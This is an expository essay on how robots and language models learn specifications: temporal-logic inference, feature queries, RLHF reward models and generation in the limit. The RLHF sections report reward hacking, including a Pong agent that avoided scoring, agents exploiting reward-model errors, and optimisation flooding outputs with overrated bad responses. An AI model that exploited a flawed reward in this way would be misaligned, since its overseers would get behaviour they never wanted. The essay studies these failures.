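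The robot can also ask directly about a feature of the task. Maya Cakmak and Andrea Thomaz, who distinguished label, demonstration and feature queries, first examined how people ask each other questions when learning a task. According to *A survey of robot learning from demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, participants in their experiments thought the robot was smartest when it asked feature queries, such as whether it should keep a particular orientation at the start. The participants were judging how smart the robot seemed, and a question can seem smart without being the most informative one available.

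In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) combine a question about a feature with a request for new demonstrations. They imagine a person teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so they pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the distance is unimportant or the person wasn't paying attention to it.

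Their learner infers how much the person values each feature, instead of a rule that accepts or rejects behaviours. The teacher in their model favours trajectories according to

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(sum over features of attention × importance × feature value)

If the attention is zero, the product is zero whatever the importance is, so the demonstrations reveal nothing about how much the person cares. The robot tries to resolve this as follows:

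1. Measure how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
2. Compare this with simulated trajectories in which the agent either pursued the feature or ignored it.
3. Find the set of features that the teacher most probably neglected.
4. Name them to the teacher ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and ask for new demonstrations that take them into account.
5. When learning from the two sets, give each feature more weight in the set where the teacher was probably attending to it.

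In simulation, the learner started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, and received up to five more. When the first ten neglected one feature, it did better than learners that requested demonstrations about random features. When they neglected two, it still did better, by an amount that depended on the pair. Another test added four irrelevant objects to the table, such as an apple and a fork. A language model first removed the features that people would not normally care about, and the method still worked.

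Merker and colleagues then had 12 people, who all knew the four aims of the task, guide a real robot arm by hand. Before they gave new demonstrations, the robot either said nothing, performed the task as it currently understood it, or named the feature it was unsure about. The named feature was always the right one, so the results do not depend on the robot's ability to detect it.

The table shows how the new demonstrations changed the quality of the learned behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst and best test trajectories.

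| What the robot did first | Average change |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 |
| Performed the task | −0.016 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 |

The improvement was small and came largely from the last step of the method, which gave the new demonstrations special weight. Without that weighting, naming the feature led to a change of −0.017. When the learner used the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant.

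However, the explanation changed what people did. Participants who had heard the feature named said they had emphasised it in 23 of 24 tasks. After watching the robot perform the task, participants emphasised only other features in 9 of 24. Naming the feature did not significantly reduce the reported workload. Five of the 12 participants liked it best, five preferred to see the robot's attempt, and two preferred no guidance.

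The importance of the weighting fits the argument about demonstrations and assumptions. The request gave the robot grounds to assume that the teacher was now attending to the laptop, and the weighting used that assumption to get more information from the new demonstrations.

The method can also miss consistent habits, because it looks for features that vary. If a teacher puts the plate down first at every dinner, the learner would conclude that the teacher was paying full attention to the order. It would not ask about the plate, even if the order was just a habit.

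## What do experiments in formal specification inference show?

In the studies with people, a robot could set the table well and still have a partly wrong rule. Formal specification inference, in which a program learns a logical formula from examples of behaviour, allows a stricter test. The experimenters usually start from a known formula, so they can check whether the learned formula accepts exactly the same behaviours. According to the survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), people mainly obtain such formulas by entering them, for example in structured English, or by having a program learn them from examples of good, and possibly also bad, behaviour.

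Roy and Huang provide the most direct evidence about label queries. Their learner asks the teacher only for labels and optional hints, and they ran it 5,540 times. It identified the right formula in every run where it received no wrong hints and compared its hypothesis with every rival. When it relied on random tests instead, many wrong formulas went undetected.

### From two labels to a delivery rule

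The learner first asks the teacher to label a few behaviours and takes one of the shortest formulas that fit the labels as its hypothesis. It then compares the hypothesis with rivals of the same size, one at a time, as described earlier. When no remaining rival of that size can be distinguished from the hypothesis, it adds the formulas of the next size that fit all the labels and continues. It stops after the largest permitted size.

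For the delivery robot described earlier, which must follow every pickup with a delivery before its next pickup, the formula is

G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver))

where → means "if ... then" and X means "at the next moment". The user first labels two behaviours. A pickup followed by a delivery is acceptable, but a pickup and a delivery at the same moment are not.

If the learner starts from these labels alone, its first guess is ¬deliver ("no delivery at the first moment"), which is a poor guess but the shortest formula that fits both labels. Four formulas of the next size also fit, including X deliver ("a delivery at the second moment"). The shortest behaviour that separates any of them from ¬deliver ends before anything happens. All four formulas reject it, because each requires something to be true at some moment. The user's rule accepts it, because without a pickup there is nothing to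 deliver. This answer rules out all four formulas, and the learner moves on to longer ones.

In the run Roy and Huang report, the user also hinted that a delivery should follow every pickup. The learner returned the correct formula after 16 labels, including the first two. Without the hint, it needed 20.

### The true formula must be on the list

Roy and Huang prove that the learner ends with a formula equivalent to the true one if five conditions hold:

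- The true formula belongs to the largest class that the learner searches.
- Whenever two formulas in that class differ, the learner can find a behaviour that separates them.
- The learner compares its hypothesis with every rival and does not run out of permitted comparisons.
- No hint has removed formulas from the search.
- The teacher labels every behaviour correctly.

Correct labels never remove the true formula, so when every remaining formula is equivalent to the hypothesis, the true formula is too. The same argument works for a robot in a particular environment, except that the learner only has to separate formulas that differ on something the robot can do there.

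The first condition can fail without warning. Suppose the learner at the dinner table considers only A and B, while the teacher objects only to the fork. The learner asks about "bowl only" and the teacher answers "acceptable", which refutes A. Only B remains, so the learner stops, even though this teacher would also accept "plate only" and an empty table.

More falsifying queries could not have revealed that the right rule was missing. Two candidates disagree about every such query, so either answer leaves one of them in the version space, which can never become empty. A question on which all the candidates agree could have helped. A and B both reject "plate only", so the answer "acceptable" would have ruled out both. Roy and Huang's learner asks such questions only by chance, in its initial sample and in the random tests it can run at the end.

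### Thirty-six formulas to find

The experiments used 36 target formulas. Twenty were about three abstract statements, and the learner could ask about any sequence of events. The other 16 were about simulated environments, and the learner could ask only about behaviours possible in them. One environment was an office with coffee, mail and plants, another was a taxi with a passenger to deliver, and two were small puzzles with a key and a locked door. A typical office rule was to fetch coffee and then go to a particular room.

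The labels came from a program that knew the target. The learner began with ten random behaviours. It repeated each task five times with different random choices, which gave 100 unrestricted runs and 80 runs in environments. Every run succeeded when the learner compared all the rivals.

In the unrestricted runs, the learner asked an average of 6.2 questions beyond the initial ten labels. For the longest targets, which had seven symbols, it searched up to 5.1 million formulas. It needed 20.9 labels on average for these targets, including the initial ten, and never more than 32. No method could guarantee to distinguish five million different hypotheses with fewer than 23 answers, although many of these formulas were equivalent.

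For the environments, Roy and Huang report an average of 2.5 further questions, which appears too low. They subtract ten initial behaviours from an average total of 12.5 labels. But some runs finished with only five labels, so the initial sample must sometimes have contained fewer than ten different behaviours, presumably because random behaviours in a small environment often repeat. A version of the learner that made fewer comparisons finished with 8.7 labels on average, so the complete version must have asked an average of at least 3.8 questions, which is still very few.

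The experimenters also gave the learner some help it would not have in practice. They capped formula size at one more than the size of the target, so the list always included the true formula and was never much longer than necessary.

The list grows quickly with the size of the formula. When Roy and Huang raised the limit from eight symbols to nine, a single run generated 31.4 million formulas, took 70 seconds and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory. By their count, which treats a negated statement as one symbol, specification A for the dinner table has nine symbols as written, two more than their longest target.

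They also tried a SAT solver, a general program for solving logical constraints, which doesn't need to store the whole list. With limits of nine and ten symbols, 14 of its 16 runs did not finish within ten minutes. In all 16, the learner had already reached a correct hypothesis and spent the remaining time ruling out other ways of writing the same formula.

### What three comparisons miss

With the shortcut mentioned earlier, the learner stops if none of three rivals leads to a question. Roy and Huang tried four ways of choosing which rivals come first. The table shows how many runs ended with the right formula.

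| Rivals compared first | Unrestricted, three rivals | Unrestricted, all rivals | Environments, three rivals | Environments, all rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 92 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 40 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Closest in behaviour to the hypothesis | 64 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 40 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Furthest in behaviour from the hypothesis | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 41 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
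| Those whose question splits the candidates most evenly | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 64 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

A learner is more likely to stop too early if it starts with the rivals closest to its hypothesis. These are the easiest to confuse with the hypothesis, but they are often the same hypothesis in different words.

Environments make this more common, because formulas that differ in general may classify everything the robot can do in the same way. The complete learner discarded about 300 equivalent rivals per run in the environments, compared with 12 to 20 in the unrestricted tasks. In the office, for example, one formula might require the robot to start at the coffee machine and another at the mail. The robot never starts in either place, so both formulas reject every possible behaviour, and no question can distinguish them. When the learner compared the shortest rivals first, it succeeded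 in only 5 of 35 runs in the office.

The shortcut saved the teacher little effort. In the environments, comparing every rival took an average of 1.8 to 3.8 more questions per run, depending on the order.

### Sixty random tests

Another way to catch a wrong hypothesis is to test it on random behaviours. Roy and Huang did this with every wrong formula the three-rival learner returned across the four orders, 44 in the unrestricted tasks and 135 in the environments.

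| Setting | Wrong formulas | Exposed within 60 tests | Exposed within 300 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted behaviours | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Environments | 135 | 3 | 21 |

In the unrestricted tasks, each test was a random sequence averaging about five moments, and any combination of the three statements could be true at each moment. These sequences were varied enough to expose 38 of the 44 errors within 30 tests and the rest within 60.

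The simulated robot chose random actions for about ten steps on average. The 300 tests exposed all 15 wrong formulas in the key-and-door puzzles, but only 6 of 105 in the office environment and none of 15 in the taxi environment.

The reason is the same as for the ten-switch lock. Suppose the taxi must eventually deliver its passenger, and the learner believes that no behaviour is acceptable. Only a completed delivery can prove this belief wrong, and a taxi that chooses among its six actions at random will almost never complete one within ten steps.

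In a targeted search, the learner compares "no behaviour is acceptable" with "the passenger must eventually arrive" and looks for something the taxi can do that only one of them accepts. It finds a sequence of actions that ends in a delivery, however unlikely that sequence would be by chance, and the teacher's label for it rules out one of the two candidates.

Roy and Huang estimated that each undetected formula was wrong about at most 0.2% of random behaviours. An error that occurs 0.2% of the time has an 11% chance of appearing in 60 tests, a 45% chance in 300, and a 95% chance in about 1,500. In the same environments, comparing all the rivals prevented all these mistakes and added fewer than four questions per run on average.

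The targeted search needs a complete model of what the robot can do. The four environments had between 62 and 154 possible states, so a program could explore them fully. A real kitchen has far more, and nobody has a complete list of them. Roy and Huang point out that if the learner only samples the possible behaviours, failing to find a disagreement doesn't show that two formulas are equivalent.

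### When an error of 0.2% matters

How much such a small error matters depends on where the behaviours come from. Suppose a company uses the learned formula to check records of robots that move much as they did in the random tests. The formula will then misclassify at most about one record in 500, which may be tolerable if the mistakes do little harm.

Unlike a random walk, a robot that plans with the formula deliberately looks for behaviours that the formula accepts. Suppose the robot in the office should fetch coffee without ever touching the plants, but the learner has found only the part about coffee. A random walk rarely reaches the coffee, so the learned formula and the intended rule rarely disagree in tests. But if the quickest route to the coffee goes through the plants, the robot will touch them every time. A formula that rejects acceptable behaviour can be just as damaging, as with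 the robot that never opens the lock.

Some errors make no practical difference. In one of Roy and Huang's runs, the learner returned FG a when the target was GF a. Both formulas require a to be true at the end of any behaviour that lasts at least one moment. They differ only on a behaviour with no moments, but Roy and Huang still counted the run as a failure.

### Hints that exclude the truth

That failure came from a misleading hint. The learner can ask what kind of problem the teacher sees, such as an unwanted event, a missing event or events in the wrong order. It can use this hint for *ranking*, which changes only which rival formulas it compares first, or for *pruning*, which makes it search the formulas that match the hint before any others.

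Correct hints helped moderately. Pruning by type of problem reduced the average number of labels from 16.2 to 14.6 in the unrestricted tasks and from 12.5 to 10.5 in the environments. Ranking hardly changed the number of labels, but it raised the three-rival shortcut's successes in the environments from 40 to 64 out of 80.

Wrong hints did no harm when the learner used them only for ranking and compared every rival. When it used them for pruning, its successes fell from 100 to 74 out of 100 runs in the unrestricted tasks, and from 80 to 43 out of 80 in the environments. If the wrong hint named a specific requirement, the learner succeeded in 58 of 100 unrestricted runs.

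This happens when the true formula is not on the list. The learner goes beyond the hint only if no formula that matches it fits the labels. Once the learner starts asking falsifying queries, at least one such formula always still fits, so it doesn't look further. A designer who isn't sure that the hints are right should therefore use them only for ranking.

A wrong label does similar damage because it permanently rules out the true formula. The simulated teacher never made a mistake. If it had mislabelled one behaviour in twenty at random, all 16 labels in a typical unrestricted run would have been correct only 44% of the time. Neider and Roy describe methods that can allow for such mistakes when learning from a fixed set of examples, by looking for a short formula that disagrees with as few labels as possible. Roy and Huang leave mistaken labels and human teachers to future work.

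### Earlier learners with shorter lists

*Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020) describes LtlTalk, a learner that searches far fewer formulas. It starts with an instruction in ordinary language and one demonstration. For example, the user asks a robot to "take one red item from (7,4)", then steers it to that tile and picks up a red item. LtlTalk assumes that the user would have stopped earlier if that had been enough, so it treats the demonstration cut off at any earlier point as unacceptable. It then produces a few short formulas that fit the evidence, and prefers those that match the words of the instruction.

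The example has four candidates for what the robot must do: take one red item, take any one item, take every red item, or cross a wet tile before taking every red item. LtlTalk first shows the robot taking a green triangle. The user rejects this, which rules out "any one item". Next, it shows the robot staying dry and taking one of two red items. The user accepts this, which leaves only "one red item". LtlTalk can also change the surroundings, so it could place two red items on the tile to separate "one" from "every".

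Gavran and colleagues ran LtlTalk on ten tasks, five times each, with five candidates per run and formulas of up to four distinct parts. It found the right formula in 38 of the 50 runs and asked 2.4 questions on average. Before the first question, the right formula ranked first in only 15 runs but was among the five candidates in 38. The questions therefore led to the right formula whenever it was among the candidates, and all 12 failures occurred because the initial list did not include it.

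Ten of these failures came from two tasks whose formulas were longer than the limit. One task was to get an item from each of two places in either order. Even with a higher limit, LtlTalk wrongly treated the order in the demonstration as compulsory until it received a second demonstration. Gavran and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss the right formula but say it rarely does in practice, though it did in almost a quarter of these runs.

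The shorter list also depended heavily on the other evidence. LtlTalk found only 9 of the 50 formulas without the instruction, and 16 without the assumption that the user would have stopped earlier. In *Learning Automata from Demonstrations, Examples, and Natural Language*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues also report that a description in words, interpreted by a large language model, makes learning from demonstrations more efficient.

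SPEX, the 2016 learner that starts with the strictest rule and relaxes it, needs the designer to supply a list of possible conditions. It works out which ones the user requires. Drachsler-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with points on a grid whose coordinates, x and y, run from 0 to 4. The user wants both coordinates to be 1 or 2, and has given (2, 2) as an example. The possible conditions include x ≤ 2, x ≥ 2, the same two for y, and x = y.

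SPEX can't test x ≤ 2 on its own, because a point with a larger x must also break either y ≤ 2 or x = y. It therefore asks about (3, 2) and (3, 3). The user rejects both, so x ≤ 2 is required. To test x ≥ 2, it asks about (1, 2). The user accepts it, so neither x ≥ 2 nor x = y is required.

Drachsler-Cohen and colleagues prove that SPEX asks as few questions as the supplied conditions allow. When they used it to learn patterns in share prices and rules about data structures, it asked far fewer questions than existing methods. But SPEX, like the other learners, can find the user's rule only if the designer has supplied the conditions needed to express it.

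### Looking for counterexamples in a machine

Other researchers have used similar methods to learn about machines instead of people's wishes. In *Active Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Linard and Tůmová (2020) use a logic for quantities that vary over time, such as speed. Their learner queries the system it is studying. As Roy and Huang explain, it generates signals to be labelled and stores what it has learned in a decision tree. It also measures how far its hypothesis is from the target and receives a counterexample if the two differ. Experiments suggest that the hypothesis converges to the target, but there is no formal proof.

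Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Mining Requirements From Closed-Loop Control Models*, developed a method for engineers who have a simulation of a controller but no precise statement of what it is supposed to do. The engineer supplies a template with gaps, such as "the speed never exceeds ___ and the engine never exceeds ___ revolutions per minute". The method then repeats three steps:

1. Fill the gaps with the strictest values that fit all the simulations so far.
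2. Search for an input that makes the simulated machine break this requirement.
3. If the search succeeds, add the new simulation and go back to step 1. Otherwise, return the requirement.

The first step resembles the cautious courier learner, which took the largest number of stops it had seen as the limit. That learner had to wait for a demonstration with more stops, but this method searches for a simulation that exceeds the limit. It needs no teacher, because anything the simulated machine does is evidence of what the machine can do. If the search finds none, the requirement may still be wrong, because the search doesn't check every input.

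The result describes what the machine does, which may not be what anyone wants. In one example, an engineer wants a car to stay below 120 miles per hour and its engine below 4,500 revolutions per minute. In simulation, the car exceeds both limits. The method can find the highest speeds that the car and engine reach, but it can't determine whether those speeds are acceptable.

Engineers can still use the method to find faults. To look for unwanted oscillations, for example, they can start with the template "the signal settles to some value within some time". Each new candidate directs the search towards behaviour that earlier simulations haven't covered. Jin and colleagues found a fault in a prototype controller for a diesel engine's airflow by mining its requirements. The search showed how the controller behaved, but a designer had to confirm that this behaviour was a fault.

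## Does the same hold for reward models learned from human judgements?

Language model developers usually learn a score instead of a formula. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a *reward model* learns to give the preferred response the higher score. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well.

The reward model takes the place of the specification and can be wrong in the same two directions. It is too permissive when it scores a bad response too high, and too strict when it scores a good one too low. Judgements on the language model's own responses are good at exposing scores that are too high. But fixed data has sometimes worked just as well, and most of the recent experiments used another model instead of human judges.

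### What a comparison leaves open

Most reward models assume that the chance of a person preferring response y to response z depends on the gap between their scores:

P(y preferred to z) = exp(score of y) / (exp(score of y) + exp(score of z))

A gap of one point means that the person prefers y 73% of the time, and a gap of three points means 95%.

Even in a fixed set, every comparison includes a response that the person liked less, which demonstrations lack. But a comparison doesn't show whether either response is acceptable. At the dinner table, a teacher who wants A prefers "plate, then bowl" to "bowl only", and so does a teacher who wants B but likes the look of a plate. This comparison can't separate the two teachers, though a label for "bowl only" would. Adding five points to every score also leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so no particular score marks where behaviour becomes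 acceptable.

It also matters which responses the learner pairs. Suppose two good responses score 10 and 11 points higher than a poor one. Each would lose to the poor response less than once in 20,000 comparisons, so comparing them with it would hardly ever show which of the two good ones is better. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) addresses this problem with an algorithm that explores deliberately, whereas simpler methods rely on the randomness of the language model's responses to explore. The number of comparisons the algorithm needs grows only polynomially with the range of the scores.

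### How optimisation finds the mistakes

A reward model can be accurate on the responses people have judged and still fail once training begins. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, explain that training changes the language model's responses, so the reward model has to score responses unlike those it learned from. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

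objective = score − β × log(new probability / starting probability)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If training fully maximised this objective, each response's new probability would be proportional to its starting probability times exp(score / β).

Suppose one kind of bad response makes up one in 100,000 of the starting model's outputs, and the reward model mistakenly scores it one point above everything else. If people compare 1,000 pairs of responses from the starting model, they have only a 2% chance of seeing even one of this kind. But with β = 0.05, full optimisation multiplies the odds of such a response by e²⁰, or about 485 million, so it makes up more than 99.9% of the optimised model's outputs.

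In practice, training stops well before this point, but it pushes in the same direction. The earlier office robot example is similar, since a robot that plans with a faulty formula seeks out the behaviour that the formula wrongly accepts.

The same pressure makes the error easier to find. Once the bad response makes up 1% of the outputs, 1,000 new comparisons would include about 20 examples of it. Another 1,000 comparisons from the starting model would probably include none.

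### A Pong player that did not try to score

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tested the difference directly in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched pairs of video clips lasting one or two seconds and chose the clip they preferred from each pair. A reward model learned from these choices while an agent trained to maximise the model's score. The agent produced new clips throughout training, so people could judge what it had most recently learned to do.

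This let people teach behaviour that they could recognise but might not be able to demonstrate. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

In a separate test, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training instead. They used simulated judges who always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. They did five runs with 700 comparisons for each simulated robotics task, and three runs with 5,500 for each Atari game.

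The learners that received comparisons only early in training did poorly. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long, repetitive volleys. Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward because the agent's behaviour changed after the comparisons ended. An untrained player probably wins few points, so the early clips may have provided little information about the value of winning them. A later comparison between a long volley and a winning shot could have provided that information.

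Because the judges were simulated and made no mistakes, poor labels can't explain the failure. But the experiment did not compare fresh judgements with additional demonstrations. A year later, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined judgements with demonstrations. In seven of nine games, the resulting agents beat a learner that only imitated demonstrations. They still sometimes exploited errors in the reward model.

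### Asking before the behaviour happens

Waiting for an agent to make a mistake is a poor plan if the mistake is dangerous. For example, people should be able to teach a self-driving car that driving off a cliff is bad before it ever does so.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) introduced ReQueST, a method that asks about imagined behaviour instead. It starts with a model of how situations begin and how actions change them. It uses this model to construct hypothetical behaviours, asks a user to score them, and trains a reward model on the answers. It looks for four kinds of behaviour:

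- those whose reward is most uncertain
- those with the highest predicted reward
- those with the lowest predicted reward
- those most unlike anything the user has already judged

Searching for behaviour with high predicted reward is the closest match to asking about behaviour that is acceptable under a permissive hypothesis. If the reward model wrongly gives a high score to driving through a barrier, an imagined drive through the barrier should rank near the top, and the user can correct the score before a real car does it. This is Klayman and Ha's positive test strategy, carried out by an optimiser. Searching for low predicted reward can reveal the opposite mistake, a good behaviour that the reward model scores too low.

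In experiments with simulated users, ReQueST trained reward models to detect unsafe states, and it significantly outperformed earlier methods when the agent moved to environments with different starting situations. However, it did no better than the other methods, and sometimes worse, when the agent was deployed in the same kind of situations it had trained in. In a two-dimensional navigation task, removing only the search for high predicted reward did not hurt performance, apparently because the other searches could compensate.

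Rahtz, Varma and colleagues later extended ReQueST to three-dimensional environments in *Avoiding Unsafe States in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, and got all the feedback from real people. The method still needs a good model of the environment, because users can only correct disasters that the learner can simulate. Roy and Huang's search similarly needed a complete model of what the robot could do.

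### Fresh judgements as a language model changes

Wolf and colleagues studied what happens when developers repeat the whole process. In each of four rounds, the current language model gave two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, a larger reward model judged the answers in place of a human, and the learner trained a new reward model and then a new language model.

The learned scores moved closer to the judge's over the rounds, and training exploited fewer errors. The gains shrank after three rounds for most methods, and a small amount of exploitation remained after four. A learner that combined the comparisons from every round did much better than learners that used them in other ways. But by the fourth round, it had four times as many comparisons as a learner that used only the latest round's, so its advantage might come from quantity as well as variety.

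A larger experiment at Google DeepMind measured how many judgements such methods could save. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a language model with nine billion parameters in four ways:

- Offline: collect every comparison from the starting model.
- Periodic: switch to responses from a newly trained model after every 25,600 comparisons.
- Online: update the language model and the reward model after every 64 comparisons.
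- Information-directed: do the same, but use the reward model's uncertainty to choose which responses to compare.

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the information-directed learner matched an offline learner that had 200,000. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that the advantage will reach a factor of 1,000 when their learner has a million comparisons.

The tenfold saving reflects more than fresh judgements, because the best learner also modelled its uncertainty and used a small change to the training rule that prevented a collapse. Earlier online methods also used fresh judgements, but they improved for a while and then became much worse. The judgements came from a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The report leaves out details needed to reproduce the results.

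It is also hard to tell how closely such experiments resemble commercial practice. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The mix of human and AI judgements behind the latest models is unknown. The book says that comparisons from a closely related model are more robust, because models write differently.

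### Searching for overrated responses

A developer can train a second language model to find a reward model's errors, rather than wait for training to reveal them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) did this with two reward models in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. The second language model is rewarded for responses that the target reward model scores above its average for ordinary responses but the other reward model scores very low. The method then keeps only the responses for which the two scores differ by an unusually large amount.

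The search exposed strange errors in three widely used reward models. Four people compared its responses with ordinary ones, without knowing which method had produced each. The table shows how often they disagreed with the target reward model's choice. The last column is for an ordinary language model trained on the reward for much longer than usual.

| Target reward model | Response that it overrated | Errors found by the targeted search | Errors found by longer training |
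|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | repeats the question | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | contains nonsense in the middle of a long text | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | has no punctuation | 79% | 18% |

Bukharin and colleagues then paired about 1,000 such errors with ordinary responses marked as better, and added the pairs to the training data of a smaller reward model. A language model trained on the corrected scores kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained on the original scores. It also trained more stably than one whose reward model had learned from random responses to other questions, which suggests the choice of bad examples matters. In the robot experiments, too, labels on random behaviours helped less than labels on chosen ones.

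However, the correction mostly delayed the collapse and improved the best performance only slightly. It also tripled the computation required. Adding many more than 1,000 errors made the results worse, perhaps because the errors were too similar.

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) used one language model to write good responses that the reward model would score too low, and another, trained on reversed preferences, to write bad responses that it would score too high. They did this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model predicted most confidently, then retrained the reward model on the corrections.

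The new reward model was more robust on average to changes such as extra length and misspelled harmful words, and it was about as accurate as the old one on ordinary pairs. Simpler searches could also find overrated bad responses, but they failed to find underrated good ones.

People didn't label the training examples in either method. Bukharin and colleagues assumed that a response was bad if their two reward models disagreed strongly about it, and human judges confirmed this only in a separate test. Pathmanathan and Huang relied on knowing which of their language models wrote good responses. The experiments therefore show that training a reward model on examples it got wrong improves it, but not that a person has to supply each correction.

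### When fixed data did as well

Several studies compared a model's own outputs with responses written by other models. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

In *InCo-DPO* (2025), the model Mistral-Base learned more from pairs written by the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than from its own. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already learned to follow instructions, learned more from their own pairs. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) tested every combination of the two sources over two rounds of training and found a similar pattern. Llama-3 always learned more from its own outputs, but outside responses worked better early in training, before a model had absorbed the basic preferences.

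How much a model's own outputs help also depends on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) held the training method fixed and varied only the source of the responses. The model's own outputs helped mostly on tasks with a correct answer, such as mathematics, and made little difference on open-ended tasks such as creative writing.

These results fit the earlier distinction between the two kinds of error. A model tends to produce bad responses that it overrates, so people judging its outputs will eventually catch the mistake. But it tends to avoid good responses that it underrates, so nobody will get to judge them. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) makes the related point that fresh comparisons can expose ranking errors hidden by fixed data, but only among responses the learner produces. A stronger model's response can show a weak model something it would rarely have written itself.

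A developer can also make better use of old judgements. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann and Ishida (2025) gave more weight to the existing comparisons that best represented what the language model now produced. Their method needed no new labels or responses and performed significantly better than standard RLHF on summarisation and chatbot data. But reweighting can't provide evidence about a kind of response that is missing from the data.

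*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) takes a more cautious approach and trains the reward model to give low scores where the fixed data provides little support. On film reviews and summaries, a language model trained only to maximise these scores, with no penalty for moving away from its starting point, did as well as or better than existing methods. Like the courier that always guesses the strictest limit, this reward model avoids overrating unfamiliar behaviour but may reject something that people would have liked.

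### How much of the formal argument applies

An argument closely related to the containment argument applies to reward models. Suppose a copy of a reward model gives ten extra points to some kind of response that appears in none of the comparisons. The two models fit the data equally well, and no number of further comparisons between other responses can distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires evidence that includes a response of the overrated kind.

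The idea of a falsifying query also applies to reward models, but as a matter of degree. When a reward model learns from a comparison, the gradient on the gap between the two scores is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The gradient is 99 times as strong when the model gave that choice a probability of 1% (1 − p = 0.99) as when it gave it 99% (1 − p = 0.01). Good responses that already score well therefore change the model little.

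A reward model has millions or billions of adjustable numbers instead of a list of candidate rules, so a human judgement changes its scores without eliminating any rule. There is therefore no count of remaining rules to limit the number of questions or show when to stop. After a correction, the model may score unpunctuated responses properly but still overrate nonsense in the middle of a long text.

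Good examples can also have effects that the formal argument does not account for. A reward model uses the same parameters to compute every score, so training it on good responses can change the scores of responses that nobody has judged. This might remove an error by luck, or make it worse.

Developers often train several reward models and look for disagreements between them, as a rough substitute for comparing rival hypotheses. Christiano and colleagues chose clips this way, but in some tasks it worked less well than choosing at random. Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05), but was a good predictor of low quality among the extreme responses their search produced (−0.70). Their search stopped succeeding after two rounds of corrections, but it would have missed any error that both reward models shared. The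 formal learners had the same weakness when the true rule was missing from their list.

Theory offers a weaker guarantee based on *coverage*, which is how well the data represents the responses that matter. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), Song and colleagues proved that methods such as DPO, which learn from a fixed set of comparisons, need those comparisons to cover the whole range of possible responses, while online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage. "Online" here means that the language model generates new responses during training, which it can do without new human judgements. Even partial coverage requires evidence about the kinds of responses the model will generate during training, and a developer who collects all the judgements beforehand has to guess what those will be.

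## Is it enough to behave acceptably without knowing the whole specification?

Someone who wants dinner on the table may not care whether the robot has the right formula or score, as long as it lays the table acceptably. Most of the arguments so far concern a learner that tries to identify the specification, but a learner could aim only to behave acceptably, or only to judge whether behaviour that someone else proposes is acceptable.

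A learner that has identified the specification can behave acceptably and judge whether any other behaviour is acceptable. But a learner doesn't need to identify the specification just to behave acceptably. A robot that has seen "plate, then bowl" can repeat it every evening without a mistake, although it can't tell specification A from specification B and couldn't judge a table with only a bowl. If copying were always possible, the robot would have little reason to ask anything.

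### New behaviour from acceptable examples alone

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) set a harder task in *Language Generation in the Limit*, in which the learner must keep producing acceptable behaviour that it has not seen. They write about strings in a language, but the strings can equally be behaviours and the language a specification. The paper by Bai and colleagues, whose learner asks about behaviours in numerical order, builds on this one.

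As in Gold's setting, the teacher eventually demonstrates every acceptable behaviour. After each demonstration, the learner proposes a new behaviour, and nobody tells it whether the proposal was acceptable. The learner *generates in the limit* if, from some point on, all its proposals are acceptable. Every candidate specification must accept infinitely many behaviours, or the learner could run out of new ones to propose.

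Sometimes a learner can behave acceptably from the start without knowing the whole specification. Suppose a courier may make either any number of stops or only an even number, and the learner doesn't know which. If the teacher demonstrates only even numbers, the learner can't be sure which rule is true, however many demonstrations it sees. But even numbers are acceptable under both rules, so it can propose those. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for any finite list of candidate specifications, there is a fixed number of different demonstrations after which a learner can keep producing new acceptable behaviours forever. As the courier example shows, no fixed number is always enough to identify the true specification.

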